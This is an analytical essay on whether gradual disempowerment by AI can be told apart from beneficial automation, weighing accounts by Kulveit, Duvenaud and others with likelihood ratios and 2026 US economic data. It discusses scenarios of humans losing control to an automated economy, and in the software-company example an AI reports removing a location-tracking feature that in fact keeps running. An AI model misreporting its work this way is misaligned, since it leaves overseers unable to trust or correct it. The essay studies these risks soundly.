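# Can gradual disempowerment by AI be told apart from beneficial automation?

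## What do the two accounts say, and why do they look alike at first?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose control over the economy, culture and the state through the ordinary spread of artificial intelligence (AI), without a coup or a machine revolt. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the hypothesis in *Position*, which they released in January 2025 and published in a version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, that July. Most earlier writing on AI catastrophe dealt with sudden takeovers by AI systems. Gradual disempowerment could happen without any AI system wanting power. It requires only that machines become a cheaper and better choice than people for most of the work societies depend on, and that firms, governments and individuals keep choosing them.

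Automation on that scale would also bring cheaper goods and better services, which is what people have generally hoped for from machines. Falling prices over the next few years could therefore accompany the start of either a good future or a loss of control. The difference is how much influence people have, meaning how much outcomes would change if what people want changed. If most voters in a country come to want cleaner rivers and the rivers become cleaner as a result, those voters have influence over the rivers. They have none if the rivers are already clean and would stay exactly as clean whatever anybody wanted.

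### The disempowerment account

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why large institutions treat people well. The first is that people have explicit controls, such as votes and purchases. The second is that institutions depend on human labour and thought, which keeps them roughly in line with human interests even where nobody votes. For example, a government that is funded by taxes on wages and fights with conscripts has a reason to keep its population healthy and reasonably cooperative.

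David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the six, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. Jan Kulveit told CBS News, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, that oil states today tend to be authoritarian because they do not rely on most of their citizens for taxes.

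AI removes the dependence, mainly through competition. CBS News illustrates this with a hammer manufacturer whose owner likes his staff and has known their families for years. A rival buys robots that make hammers faster and cheaper, most customers want the cheapest hammer, and the owner must do the same or close. Duvenaud accepts the economist's reply that people will always be employable at some wage, since some trade always benefits both sides, but he doubts the trade will be worth the trouble. Employers do not want to hire twelve-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and he expects firms built around machines to see adults in much the same way, as slow, error-prone and a little irresponsible to involve in anything important.

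Similar reasoning applies to the state. A coup today requires the cooperation of many soldiers, who may refuse. With an automated army, it might require only the few people with administrator access. On culture, Duvenaud argues that groups whose customs harmed them used to shrink or copy their neighbours. He gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex. AI systems that produce culture and exchange it among themselves could spread ideas without this selection. Kulveit and colleagues add that losing influence in one area leads to losses in others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and both shape the economy. The end point is lock-in, after which people cannot regain the influence they have lost.

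That end point could take two forms, one worse than the other. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or grow richer but lose their share of influence. Duvenaud pictures people enjoying luxury apartments while a machine economy they no longer direct grows around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. He imagines a family living comfortably on an acre of land outside the economy. Eventually the machine economy runs short of land or energy, and the rest of society comes to see the acre as a waste because the same resources could run millions of virtual beings. He notes that property taxes already push older people out of houses larger than they need.

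The second version requires more steps than the first. Duvenaud acknowledges that he has no decisive argument for why people could not go on collecting a small share of an enormous economy forever, but he claims they would be in a very vulnerable position. The first version, relative disempowerment, needs only the earlier steps, though those depend on the contestable historical claim that states granted rights mainly because they needed workers and soldiers.

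### The benign account and the slow-change account

In the benign account, machines take over much of the work, living standards rise, and people keep the power to redirect or reverse the change. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend the economic half of this account. They expect full automation to push wages down, possibly below subsistence, but still expect most people to become vastly better off, because people also get income from shares, houses, pensions and other transfers. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to bring about full automation as soon as possible, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

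Barnett and colleagues cite child labour as a historical precedent. Farm and factory machines made children's work unnecessary, and families sent the children to school. Rich countries have also raised public social spending from under 10 per cent of GDP to between 15 and 35 per cent in about a century, and much of it goes to people who work little or not at all. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if automation multiplied output tenfold, which they call a very conservative estimate, and US tax revenue grew in proportion, the country could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult over $150,000 a year on average. They do not expect the rich to block this, because they think the rich would already have abolished progressive taxation if they could.

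The spending record is good evidence that states will support people whose labour they do not need, but weaker evidence about what would happen if states needed almost nobody's labour. Today's pensioners vote in countries that still run on the work of their children, so the record also fits Duvenaud's story about being needed fairly well. The essay by Barnett and colleagues also cites Qatar, which fits that story less well because migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and citizens enjoy generous pensions. But Qatar is a gas-rich monarchy, close to the kind of state that Kulveit cites as a warning. Its citizens' prosperity supports the forecast about living standards but does not show how much say they have.

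The benign account therefore needs a separate argument about influence. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, gives the simplest one, that people will keep the power to vote, to elect representatives and to regulate AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues, makes a fuller case. It argues that if machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and that governments can tax any wages machines do earn. People with money still decide what culture sells, even if AI produces nearly all of it. Officials keep their formal powers and gain truthful advisers. On this view, delegation (handing a task or decision to an AI system) is not a loss in itself, because a competent and loyal system may carry out a person's wishes better than the person could. Because the process is gradual, people would also have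 time to notice problems and respond.

Much depends on alignment, which means making AI systems do what the people in charge of them intend. The critic thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either assume that alignment partly fails or end with power concentrated in a few human hands. In rough notes, the critic guesses that a case where alignment succeeds and every human still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Allowing for extreme concentration is an important concession, because if a few hundred owners and officials steer the world, almost everyone else's wishes no longer make a difference. The benign account therefore requires influence to stay widely spread, not merely to remain with some humans.

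Defenders of the original paper have replied to objections about both ownership and advice. *Also very rough response*, a forum comment, argues that the economic objection amounts to hoping that everyone owns index funds and the state taxes AIs, and it questions whether a fund could track such an economy. In 2025, Duvenaud made the similar point that most of the large AI companies were private and ordinary savers had no direct way to buy into them.

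Duvenaud calls loyal AI advisers the biggest reason for hope, but he has two doubts. People can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate against it, as they did before the First World War, and governments may not permit AI systems that help citizens organise against them. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* adds that giving everyone a personal adviser helps somewhat, but people would still have to compete with states and corporations, which pursue goals of their own.

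Unlike the other two accounts, the slow-change account holds that AI's effect on the economy and institutions will stay modest for decades, because organisations take a long time to rebuild themselves around a new technology and buyers want a human being to do certain work. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of live concerts, and reports that AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labour falls soon after 2100. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. Years in which little changes are evidence for the slow-change account, but they do not show that people would keep control if machines did take over most work.

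### Why the early years look the same

Early prosperity has been part of the disempowerment account from the start. Kulveit and colleagues warn that economic growth may mask the shift in economic power. Duvenaud went further in his 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded on 21 August 2025, saying that the short run "probably looks really good for the average human", with almost every good and service becoming much cheaper. He thinks this phase could last a long time, and that the frightening part comes after the machine economy has doubled often enough for some basic resource to run short. But he suspects that people might lose the contest for political power sooner.

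Duvenaud also expects politics to feel better at first. He predicts that politicians who lean on AI advisers will be more effective and that voters will feel better represented by them, "in the short run at least". Both accounts already fit with cheap goods, but this prediction widens their overlap considerably, because voters' sense of having a say looks like evidence of their actual influence. Duvenaud expects that sense to improve while their influence declines.

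In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research institute, says that the loss of human agency might not feel like a loss and could feel like "a convenience, a relief". He considers agenda control the most subtle mechanism, in which an AI system casts no vote but shapes the options people see. For example, a committee choosing among three good proposals has no reason to feel deprived of a fourth it never saw.

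Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon model group decisions by counting the humans and AI systems in the coalitions able to settle an outcome. The danger, they write in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), is that "no single change appears catastrophic." Each act of delegation can be sensible on its own.

Generous redistribution, which Barnett and colleagues offer as a reason for confidence, also appears in a disempowerment scenario in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). In it, automated farms lower food prices, people love AI-made entertainment, and several governments tax heavily and share out the proceeds. Nobody revolts, partly because life has improved and partly because resistance seems pointless. By the time the pattern is obvious, switching off the automated systems would cause immediate collapse. The scenario is invented and isn't evidence that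 events will go this way, but it shows that the disempowerment account is compatible with many improvements in people's lives.

Cheap goods and satisfied customers are therefore weak evidence between the two accounts, since each makes them likely. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim to have a better test ready. Among the open research questions in their paper is how to tell AI that helpfully augments people from AI that harmfully displaces them. The disempowerment and benign accounts agree about living standards in the early years and differ about influence, which is much harder to measure:

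| Account | Living standards, early | Living standards, late | Influence, early | Influence, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment | Rise | Stay high (relative version) or fall below basic needs (absolute version) | Begins to fall, perhaps unnoticed | Too low for people to regain it |
| Benign | Rise | Far above today's | People delegate tasks and can take them back | People can still redirect or reverse the change |
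| Slow-change | Rise modestly | Rise modestly for decades | AI changes little | AI changes little for decades |

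## When can evidence tell two hypotheses apart?

An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, shows how much the observation should count. Cheap goods are weak evidence here because they are about as probable under gradual disempowerment as under beneficial automation.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

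The theorem is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of a rival. Prior odds are the odds before an observation, and posterior odds are the odds after it:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. From here on, the numerator uses the disempowerment account and the denominator uses the benign account, unless another pair is specified. A ratio above one therefore favours the disempowerment account.

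Suppose someone thinks the benign account is four times as probable as the disempowerment account, so her prior odds for disempowerment are 1 to 4. She then learns that the price of legal advice has halved. She gives this a probability of 0.95 under the disempowerment account and 0.90 under the benign one, so the ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. If these are the only two possibilities, her probability for disempowerment rises from 20 to 21 per cent. An observation with a ratio of 6 would have raised it to 60 per cent.

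Kass and Raftery stress in *Bayes Factors* (1995) that evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the same factor, whatever the prior odds were. An optimist and a pessimist about AI can therefore agree on how much a piece of news should change their odds, even if they still disagree afterwards.

Some philosophers and statisticians leave out the prior odds and rely on the law of likelihood, associated with the philosopher Ian Hacking. Under this law, data support one hypothesis over another exactly when the first makes the data more probable. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a critical post, cites the statistician Richard Royall for the claim that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* counts Royall among the prominent defenders of this approach and also cites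 work by Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober.

Evidence can support a hypothesis in this sense and still leave it improbable. The hypothesis that a secret committee has fixed every election for a century makes each result certain, so under the law, every result supports it over ordinary politics. Few people should believe it, because its prior odds are so low. According to the critical post, defenders also generally restrict the law to hypotheses that fix an exact probability for the data. The disempowerment account is a composite hypothesis whose versions predict different things, so its overall predictions depend on how much weight each version gets.

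Suppose someone gives disempowerment a probability of 10 per cent, the benign account 40 per cent and slow change 50 per cent, and that cheap legal advice had only a 30 per cent chance of appearing under slow change. After the news, disempowerment rises to about 16 per cent and the benign account to 60, while slow change falls to 25. Disempowerment has gained almost entirely at the expense of slow change, and its odds against the benign account have hardly moved. Someone who reads every leap in AI as a sign of disempowerment may be mistaking evidence against slow change for evidence against the benign account.

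### How large a ratio matters?

From here on, a ratio between 1/2 and 2 is "near one", a ratio above 3 or below 1/3 is "informative", and a ratio above 10 or below 1/10 is "strong". Anything between 2 and 3, or between 1/3 and 1/2, is a slight lean. These bands resemble two published scales, one from Harold Jeffreys, who developed this way of weighing scientific theories in the 1930s, and one from Kass and Raftery:

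| Ratio | Band | Jeffreys, simplified | Kass and Raftery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Near one | Not worth more than a bare mention | Not worth more than a bare mention |
| 2 to 3 | Slight lean | Not worth more than a bare mention | Not worth more than a bare mention |
| 3 to 10 | Informative | Substantial (from 3.2) | Positive |
| 10 to 20 | Strong | Strong | Positive |
| 20 to 100 | Strong | Strong | Strong |
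| Over 100 | Strong | Decisive | Strong, then very strong above 150 |

The labels are conventions. Kass and Raftery call such categories a "rough descriptive statement" and cite Evett's argument that forensic evidence alone should be enough to convict only if it brings the odds of guilt to at least 1,000 to 1. According to *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022), Hacking himself came to doubt that a given ratio represents the same strength of evidence in every application.

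In genetics or particle physics, a statistical model often gives the probability of an observation under each hypothesis. Nobody has such a model for the future of human influence, so the likelihood ratios from here on are reasoned judgements unless a source supplies them. A reader who finds one implausible can replace it and see what changes. Judged ratios seem worth using because people have to form some view about AI before anyone has a model, and a stated ratio is at least easier to criticise than a general impression. Strict followers of the law of likelihood would still refuse to make the comparison, since they accept only objective likelihoods. A judged ratio of 1.5 is best treated as near one, though, because an equally careful person might have said 0.8.

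### Why twenty statistics can count as little more than one

Small ratios can combine into a larger one. Twenty observations like the halved legal fees, each with a ratio of 1.06, have a combined ratio of about 2.9 if the observations are independent. That would raise the earlier example's 20 per cent to 42 per cent. A single observation with a ratio of 6 would raise it more.

Observations are independent if, under either account, learning some of them doesn't change the probability of the others. Statistics on AI adoption are not independent. The share of firms that use AI, the number of people who use a chatbot each week and the sales of AI subscriptions all rise largely because AI has become cheap and useful, so someone who has seen two of these figures rise sharply would expect the third to do the same, whichever account is true.

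The correct method, which Kass and Raftery describe, is to take the observations in order and calculate the probability of each one given those before it. Suppose the first statistic has the usual ratio of 1.06, and each of the nineteen that follow has a probability of 0.99 under the disempowerment account and 0.985 under the benign one. The ratio for all twenty together is then about 1.16, well inside the near-one band.

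Errors of judgement also compound. If the benign account really gave each observation a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.90, the ratio for a single observation would rise only from 1.06 to 1.19, a difference hardly anyone could detect by reflection. But the product of twenty independent ratios would rise from 2.9 to about 31. A case for either account that rests on many small hints is therefore fragile, even if the hints are independent.

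Dependence between observations sometimes makes evidence stronger. Under both gradual disempowerment and beneficial automation, voters will sometimes change how much they care about clean rivers, and rivers will often stay much the same for years, so neither fact alone is strong evidence. But if voters come to care far more about clean rivers and the rivers then stay just as dirty for a decade, the combination is considerably more probable if those voters have lost influence. Using this kind of evidence requires a record of both what people wanted and what they got.

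### Observational equivalence

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent, relative to a set of observations and a date, if they give the same probability to every result that those observations could produce by that date. The probabilities must match for combinations of results as well as for single ones, as the rivers show. When they do, every likelihood ratio is one, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds and more data of the same kind will not help tell the hypotheses apart.

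At a busy pedestrian crossing, somebody presses the button in every cycle of the lights, and the green man appears in every cycle. The button may control the lights, or it may be connected to nothing while the lights run on a timer. Someone could record only the presses and the lights for a month without learning which is true, because both hypotheses predict the same record.

The timer and working-button hypotheses are equivalent only relative to what the bystander has been watching, so other evidence could tell them apart. The bystander could make a new kind of observation by opening the box and tracing the wire, or intervene by persuading everyone to leave the button alone for one cycle. If the probability of a green man without a press is 0.98 with a timer and 0.02 with a working button, seeing one favours the timer by about 50 to 1.

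### Equivalent so far, or for ever?

Philosophers of science disagree about whether there are rival theories that no evidence could ever tell apart. Bas van Fraassen gives an example from Newton's physics. One theory adds to Newton's laws that the universe as a whole is at rest in absolute space, and another adds that it drifts at a constant ten kilometres a second. Both make the same predictions about everything anyone could ever observe. Van Fraassen holds more generally that a person can accept what a theory implies about observable things without believing the rest.

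Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked the general use of such examples in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991). Singh (2022) sets out their reasoning in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*. What people can observe depends on their knowledge and technology, which change. Theories also yield predictions only when combined with other assumptions, such as how a measuring device works, and scientists revise and add to those assumptions. Two theories that look equivalent today may therefore make different testable predictions later, so any verdict of equivalence is provisional.

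Laudan and Leplin also argued that theories with the same observable consequences can have unequal support. One of their examples is the theory that regularly reading scripture brings on puberty in boys. Researchers could have a thousand seven-year-old boys read scripture for nine years and find that all of them had reached puberty by sixteen. The theory predicts this result, but the result doesn't support it, since the boys would have reached puberty anyway. In much the same way, the disempowerment account predicts cheap goods, but cheap goods don't support it, since beneficial automation would also produce them.

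Their argument shows that an equivalence can end, but not that every one will. Under Newton's theory, for example, no instrument could measure the drift of the universe. Critics of van Fraassen's example reply that the physics doesn't need the drift, so the supposed rivals hardly differ. Influence is unlike that drift because it concerns what would happen if people's wishes changed, and wishes do change. So the disempowerment and benign accounts may fit the prices and sales seen so far equally well, yet later evidence could tell them apart.

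### How economists break an equivalence

Economists call their version of this difficulty the identification problem. Suppose an economist wants to know how strongly buyers of wild berries respond to the price. Each week she sees one price and one quantity, which depend on both buyers and pickers, and both groups change slightly from week to week for reasons she cannot see. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, showed that she could not get the answer from such data, however many weeks she recorded.

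He imagined a prankster who knows the true demand and supply equations, mixes them in fixed proportions and presents the mixture as the demand equation. Suppose that, apart from small weekly shifts, true demand is 10 − 2 × price and true supply is 1 + price. Two thirds of the demand equation plus one third of the supply equation gives 7 − price. All three lines meet at a price of 3 and a quantity of 4. Because the prankster mixes the weekly shifts in the same proportions, every week's data fit the false demand equation as well as the true one, even though the false one halves buyers' response to price.

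The economist can use rainfall to detect the prankster's mixture if rain changes how many berries the pickers bring in but doesn't affect buyers' demand. As rainfall varies, supply then shifts while demand stays the same, so the prices and quantities trace out the demand line. The mixture would contain rainfall, which doesn't belong in a demand equation. The method fails if rain has no effect on supply. The assumption that rain doesn't affect demand has to come from knowledge of the world, since prices and quantities alone cannot establish it. Variation in rainfall also doesn't show how pickers respond to prices. To learn that, the economist needs something that affects buyers but not pickers, such as a change in incomes.

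A close match between what people want and what AI-run firms supply is similarly ambiguous. The firms may be following people's wishes, or they may have shaped those wishes to suit what they already sell. Seeing the match persist for another year would not show which is happening. It would help to see a change in wishes that the firms did not cause, such as one caused by a health scare about sugar, provided the scare did not also affect the firms directly. Researchers could then measure pass-through, which is how much a change in what people want changes what firms, AI systems or governments do.

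Sargent's *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality* compares a model in which changes in the money supply affect output with one in which only the unpredicted part of those changes does. As long as the monetary authorities keep to a single policy rule, the two models fit the data equally well, down to the unexplained errors. But they support opposite advice. In the first model, the authorities can steady the economy by responding to events, while in the second, one predictable rule works as well as another.

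A change in policy can separate the models, because only a relationship that reflects how the economy works should survive it. Sargent and Salih Neftci found such a change in American policy, in 1965. The relationship in the first model changed when policy did. The data came close to rejecting the second model at the usual threshold, but did not. Sargent called this evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular", which seems fair given how narrowly the second model passed. Still, it helped to tell the models apart, which a longer run of data under one policy could not have done.

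The date in the definition of equivalence matters a great deal for AI. The disempowerment and benign accounts predict different late outcomes, so waiting long enough might well separate them. But if the difference appeared only after lock-in, people would learn which account was true too late to regain their influence. Observations are more valuable if people can make them, or produce them by an intervention, while delegation is still reversible.

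## What do adoption, prices and wages show?

People who argue about AI and the economy often cite AI adoption by firms, prices, wages and labour's share of income (the part of the value of output that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital). The United States publishes recent figures on all four. The disempowerment and benign accounts predict similar figures for the early years, so the data are more useful for testing the slow-change account.

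### Adoption

The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of American businesses every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share using AI at 17 to 20 per cent between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026, with 20 to 23 per cent expecting to use it within six months. According to the trade news site TechInformed, a paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis puts the share at just over 21 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, close to what firms had forecast six months earlier. Firms' forecasts were less accurate in 2023, when they expected the share to grow by more than a quarter in six months and it grew by 14 per cent.

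Other ways of counting give higher numbers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI (which produces text, images or code) for work.

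The speed of adoption is harder to judge because the Census Bureau changed its question about AI use in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). It had asked about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about AI in any of a firm's "business functions", so a firm that uses AI only for its accounts may newly count as a user. The reported share of firms using AI rose from about 9 per cent in the middle of 2025 to about 18 per cent at the end of the year, but Poleg warns against treating the jump as pure growth. Use was already rising quickly before the change. Allen puts the increase at 68 per cent in the year to September 2025.

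The disempowerment account predicts rising use of AI, mainly because of competition. The first version of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that firms with strict human oversight will be outcompeted by firms that hand control to AI. It adds that a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train, and that employing people involves minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions that mostly don't apply to AI systems. But these are equally good reasons to expect adoption under the benign account. A haulage company that can save money by letting AI plan its routes will do so whether or not people keep the power to redirect the economy.

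Very fast adoption would be evidence against slow change. Suppose three quarters of firms came to use AI within a few years, and that this had a probability of 0.9 under both the disempowerment and benign accounts and 0.2 under the slow-change account. It would favour each of the first two over slow change by 4.5 to 1 and leave the odds between them unchanged. As with cheap legal advice, disempowerment would become more probable only because slow change became less probable.

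Only about one firm in five uses AI, and the share rose by at most a few percentage points in the first half of 2026. People who expect slow change might also argue that a firm can buy a subscription in an afternoon but needs decades to reorganise around it. The evidence therefore seems to count only weakly against slow change, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

### Empowering and disempowering uses

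*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that many proposed measures fail to separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. In its example, everyone uses AI to write all their code. They would not necessarily have lost power in any important sense, and many would be pleased to have so much valuable work done for them.

Imagine two software companies that each report that AI writes 90 per cent of their code. Managers at both decide that their app should stop recording customers' locations. At one company, an engineer describes the change, reads the code the AI produces and confirms that the recording has stopped. At the other, the AI reports that it has removed the feature, but nobody on the staff understands the program well enough to check, and the app keeps saving locations to a forgotten database. People at the first company have at least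 as much influence over their product as before AI, and perhaps more because they can make changes faster, while people at the second have lost some. The 90 per cent figure is the same at both, so the objection succeeds, and the ratio for AI-written code between the disempowerment and benign accounts is about one.

A company that publishes such a figure about itself may also have a coding tool to sell, which would give it a reason to report a high number. And in a share of all lines written, every line counts equally, whether it belongs to a routine test or to the code that moves customers' money.

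The post recommends supplementing adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. It also suggests asking how well people can predict what a system will do, since someone who holds "a remote control to the universe" without knowing what the buttons do has little real power. In another example, an artist who can realise a particular vision has more power than one who prompts an image generator, which is closer to curating. Similarly, a programmer with a definite design in mind has more power than one who accepts whichever version seems to run. The post also mentions rubber-stamping, which researchers could detect by sending reviewers work they should reject.

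Very low adoption would still be evidence that disempowerment had not begun, because people could not yet have lost much influence to AI if hardly any firms used it. If the argument about competition is right, firms that leave decisions to AI should grow at the expense of firms whose staff can overrule it. This could also happen under the benign account, if AI became reliable enough to need little supervision, but it is less likely there. Comparing firms' growth by how much authority their staff keep would therefore give better evidence than counting users.

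### Prices

Both accounts predict cheap goods, but American consumers do not have them yet. According to NPR's *Hiring jumps* (2026), inflation reached 3.7 per cent in September 2026, after the war with Iran caused a sharp jump in energy prices. The prediction is so far unconfirmed, but the inflation figure is not good evidence against it, because a technology that a fifth of firms use could hardly offset an energy shock of that kind.

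The general price level is also a poor measure of AI's effects, since it depends heavily on central banks. AI could halve the cost of legal advice while the Federal Reserve's policy kept average prices rising. A better measure is how long someone has to work to afford a particular thing. But by this measure, cheaper goods and higher real wages (wages adjusted for inflation) are partly the same observation. If an hour's pay comes to buy twice as many restaurant meals, an economist could describe the change as cheaper food or as better pay, so treating these as separate evidence would count one fact twice.

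The price of a fixed AI capability is a narrower measure. It is the cost of having AI do a given job to a given standard, such as translating a 300-page manual with no more than ten errors. The standard has to stay fixed because the newest systems may cost more than older ones even as the price of doing the old job falls sharply.

A steep fall in the price of AI is almost certain under both the disempowerment and benign accounts. It is also very likely under the slow-change account, in which delay comes from organisations and buyers, not the technology. If the probabilities were 0.95, 0.95 and 0.85, the likelihood ratio would be 1 between the disempowerment and benign accounts, and only about 1.1 for either of them over slow change. Cheap AI would be stronger evidence against slow change if it made tutoring, medical advice or house repairs much cheaper. The prices of land and energy may move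 differently, because machines need both.

### Wages

Real pay has roughly stagnated in 2026. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show real hourly earnings 1.2 per cent higher in February than a year before, 0.2 per cent higher in March and 0.8 per cent lower in May. In September they were 0.7 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to the Bureau's *Real average hourly earnings decreased 0.7 percent*, and in October they were unchanged. The quick reversal between February and May probably has more to do with energy prices than with AI, since adoption changed little in those months.

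There is also no sign that employers have stopped needing people. NPR reports that unemployment was 4.1 per cent in October and that employers added 165,000 jobs that month. The total hours Americans work have barely grown in the current expansion, but *October Jobs Report*, an economics newsletter, attributes this to retirement, deportations and lower immigration. AI is also creating some factory work. The newsletter reports 101,000 more manufacturing jobs than in December 2025 and attributes most of the gain to the construction of data centres, which house the computers that run AI.

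Real hourly compensation, a broader measure of pay, was 1.0 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 5 November. Compensation includes wages, benefits, employers' contributions and an estimate for the self-employed, so it can rise while hourly earnings fall.

A strong rise in wages would not have been very reassuring about disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues draw a wage curve, inspired by Korinek and Suh's 2024 simulations, for an economy in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks to zero over a fixed period. In their curve, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

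A small example shows how automation can raise wages. Making one unit of a product takes ten one-hour tasks. There are 100 workers, who can do any of the tasks, and 300 machines, which work as fast as people but only on tasks that engineers have automated. Without automation, the workers make 10 units an hour. Once engineers have automated five of the tasks, the workers can concentrate on the other five, and output doubles to 20 units an hour. Some machines stand idle because there are too few workers to do the remaining tasks, so the number of workers limits output. One more worker would add a fifth of a unit an hour, up from a tenth before automation. If employers compete for staff, pay will rise with the amount an extra worker adds.

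| Tasks automated | Units made per hour | Units an extra worker would add per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 5 of 10 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 7 of 10 | 33 | 0.33 |
| 8 of 10 | 40 | 0.10 |
| 10 of 10 | 40 | 0.10 |

When engineers automate the eighth task, 100 workers could do enough of the remaining two tasks to make 50 units an hour, but that would also take 400 hours of work on the automated tasks, and there are only 300 machines. So 20 workers move to the automated tasks, and an extra worker is now worth no more than an extra machine. Pay falls by 70 per cent, even though output rises by a fifth and two tasks still need people.

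When wages fall depends on the number of machines. With 1,000 machines, wages would keep rising until engineers had automated nine tasks. If machines stayed plentiful and buyers always insisted on a person for the tenth task, as they might for live music, wages would not collapse. The example also leaves out new kinds of work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, but they think AI may compete with people across nearly all mental work, including the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. Whether the curve describes the future depends largely on whether they are right.

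Rising wages in the early years therefore do not count against the disempowerment account. A later collapse would not favor it over the benign account either, because Barnett and colleagues also expect full automation to push wages down. The stagnant pay of 2026 is perhaps 1.2 times as likely under the disempowerment account as under the benign one, because some versions of the benign account have AI making each worker more valuable, which should raise pay.

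### Labour's share of income

Workers in American businesses outside farming received 53.0 per cent of the value of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. Of the four observations, this one looks most like a warning sign, because Kulveit and colleagues expect labour's share to drift towards zero.

They also write that labour's share of American GDP stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, but the gap between 60 and 53 does not measure a recent fall, because the bureau's figure leaves out government, non-profit organisations and households. Small movements in the bureau's own series are also unreliable because the figures get revised. In August its *Productivity and Costs* release put the second-quarter share at 52.9 per cent, and in September the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered it to 52.8. Later revisions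 must have raised it, since the bureau now describes 53.0 as the lowest on record. The bureau plans to revise the third-quarter figure on 8 December.

The low share could also have causes other than AI. Labour's share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that unit, so it falls whenever prices rise faster than labour costs. The bureau's first estimates for the business sector show that, in the year to the second quarter of 2026, labour costs per unit rose by 1.4 per cent and prices by 4.7 per cent. Non-labour payments, such as profits and rent, rose by 8.6 per cent per unit. AI may have contributed to the fall in labour's share by letting firms produce more with the same staff. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search site, lists early effects of AI, greater efficiency and better use of existing workers as possible reasons for recent productivity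 gains. Expensive energy could also have contributed, because when the price of crude jumps, an oil company earns more without hiring anyone.

Suppose AI were responsible and the trend continued for decades. Output grows fivefold, from 100 to 500, while labour's share drops from 60 per cent to 20. Workers' total income still rises, from 60 to 100. The remaining 400 goes to the owners of capital, but the labour share doesn't show who they are. They could be pension funds and a public investment fund that pays every citizen a dividend, or they could be fifty founders. Taxes and transfers could then change the distribution. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version of relative disempowerment in which people live well on investments or a basic income while labour's share approaches zero. A near-zero labour share and widespread wealth are therefore each compatible with both gradual disempowerment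 and beneficial automation.

Labour's share is still worth watching because work gives people leverage that other income may not. Nurses can strike, and engineers can refuse to join a company they dislike. Someone who lives on dividends can boycott a product but has no labour to withdraw, and someone who lives on a state benefit depends on the government to keep paying it. Voters might be able to protect those payments, but labour's share provides no evidence about whether governments would still listen to them.

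A ratio of about 1.2 in favour of the disempowerment account seems reasonable, because machines displace labour in every version of that account, while in some versions of the benign account people use AI as a tool and keep most of their share.

### Evidence on slow change

The slow-change account best fits the data on productivity, the amount that workers produce per hour. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the latest quarter, but a single quarter is weak evidence, especially as the bureau has just revised the previous quarter's figure from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. The slow-change account predicts ordinary growth. The other two predict extraordinary growth eventually, but not necessarily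 by 2026.

The table gives judged probabilities for the main observations. The ratios in the last two columns compare disempowerment with each of its rivals.

| Observation, United States, 2026 | Disempowerment | Benign | Slow change | Ratio to benign | Ratio to slow change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a fifth of firms use AI | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Consumer prices rise by 3.7 per cent | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
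| Real hourly earnings fall slightly | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Labour's share is at a record low | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
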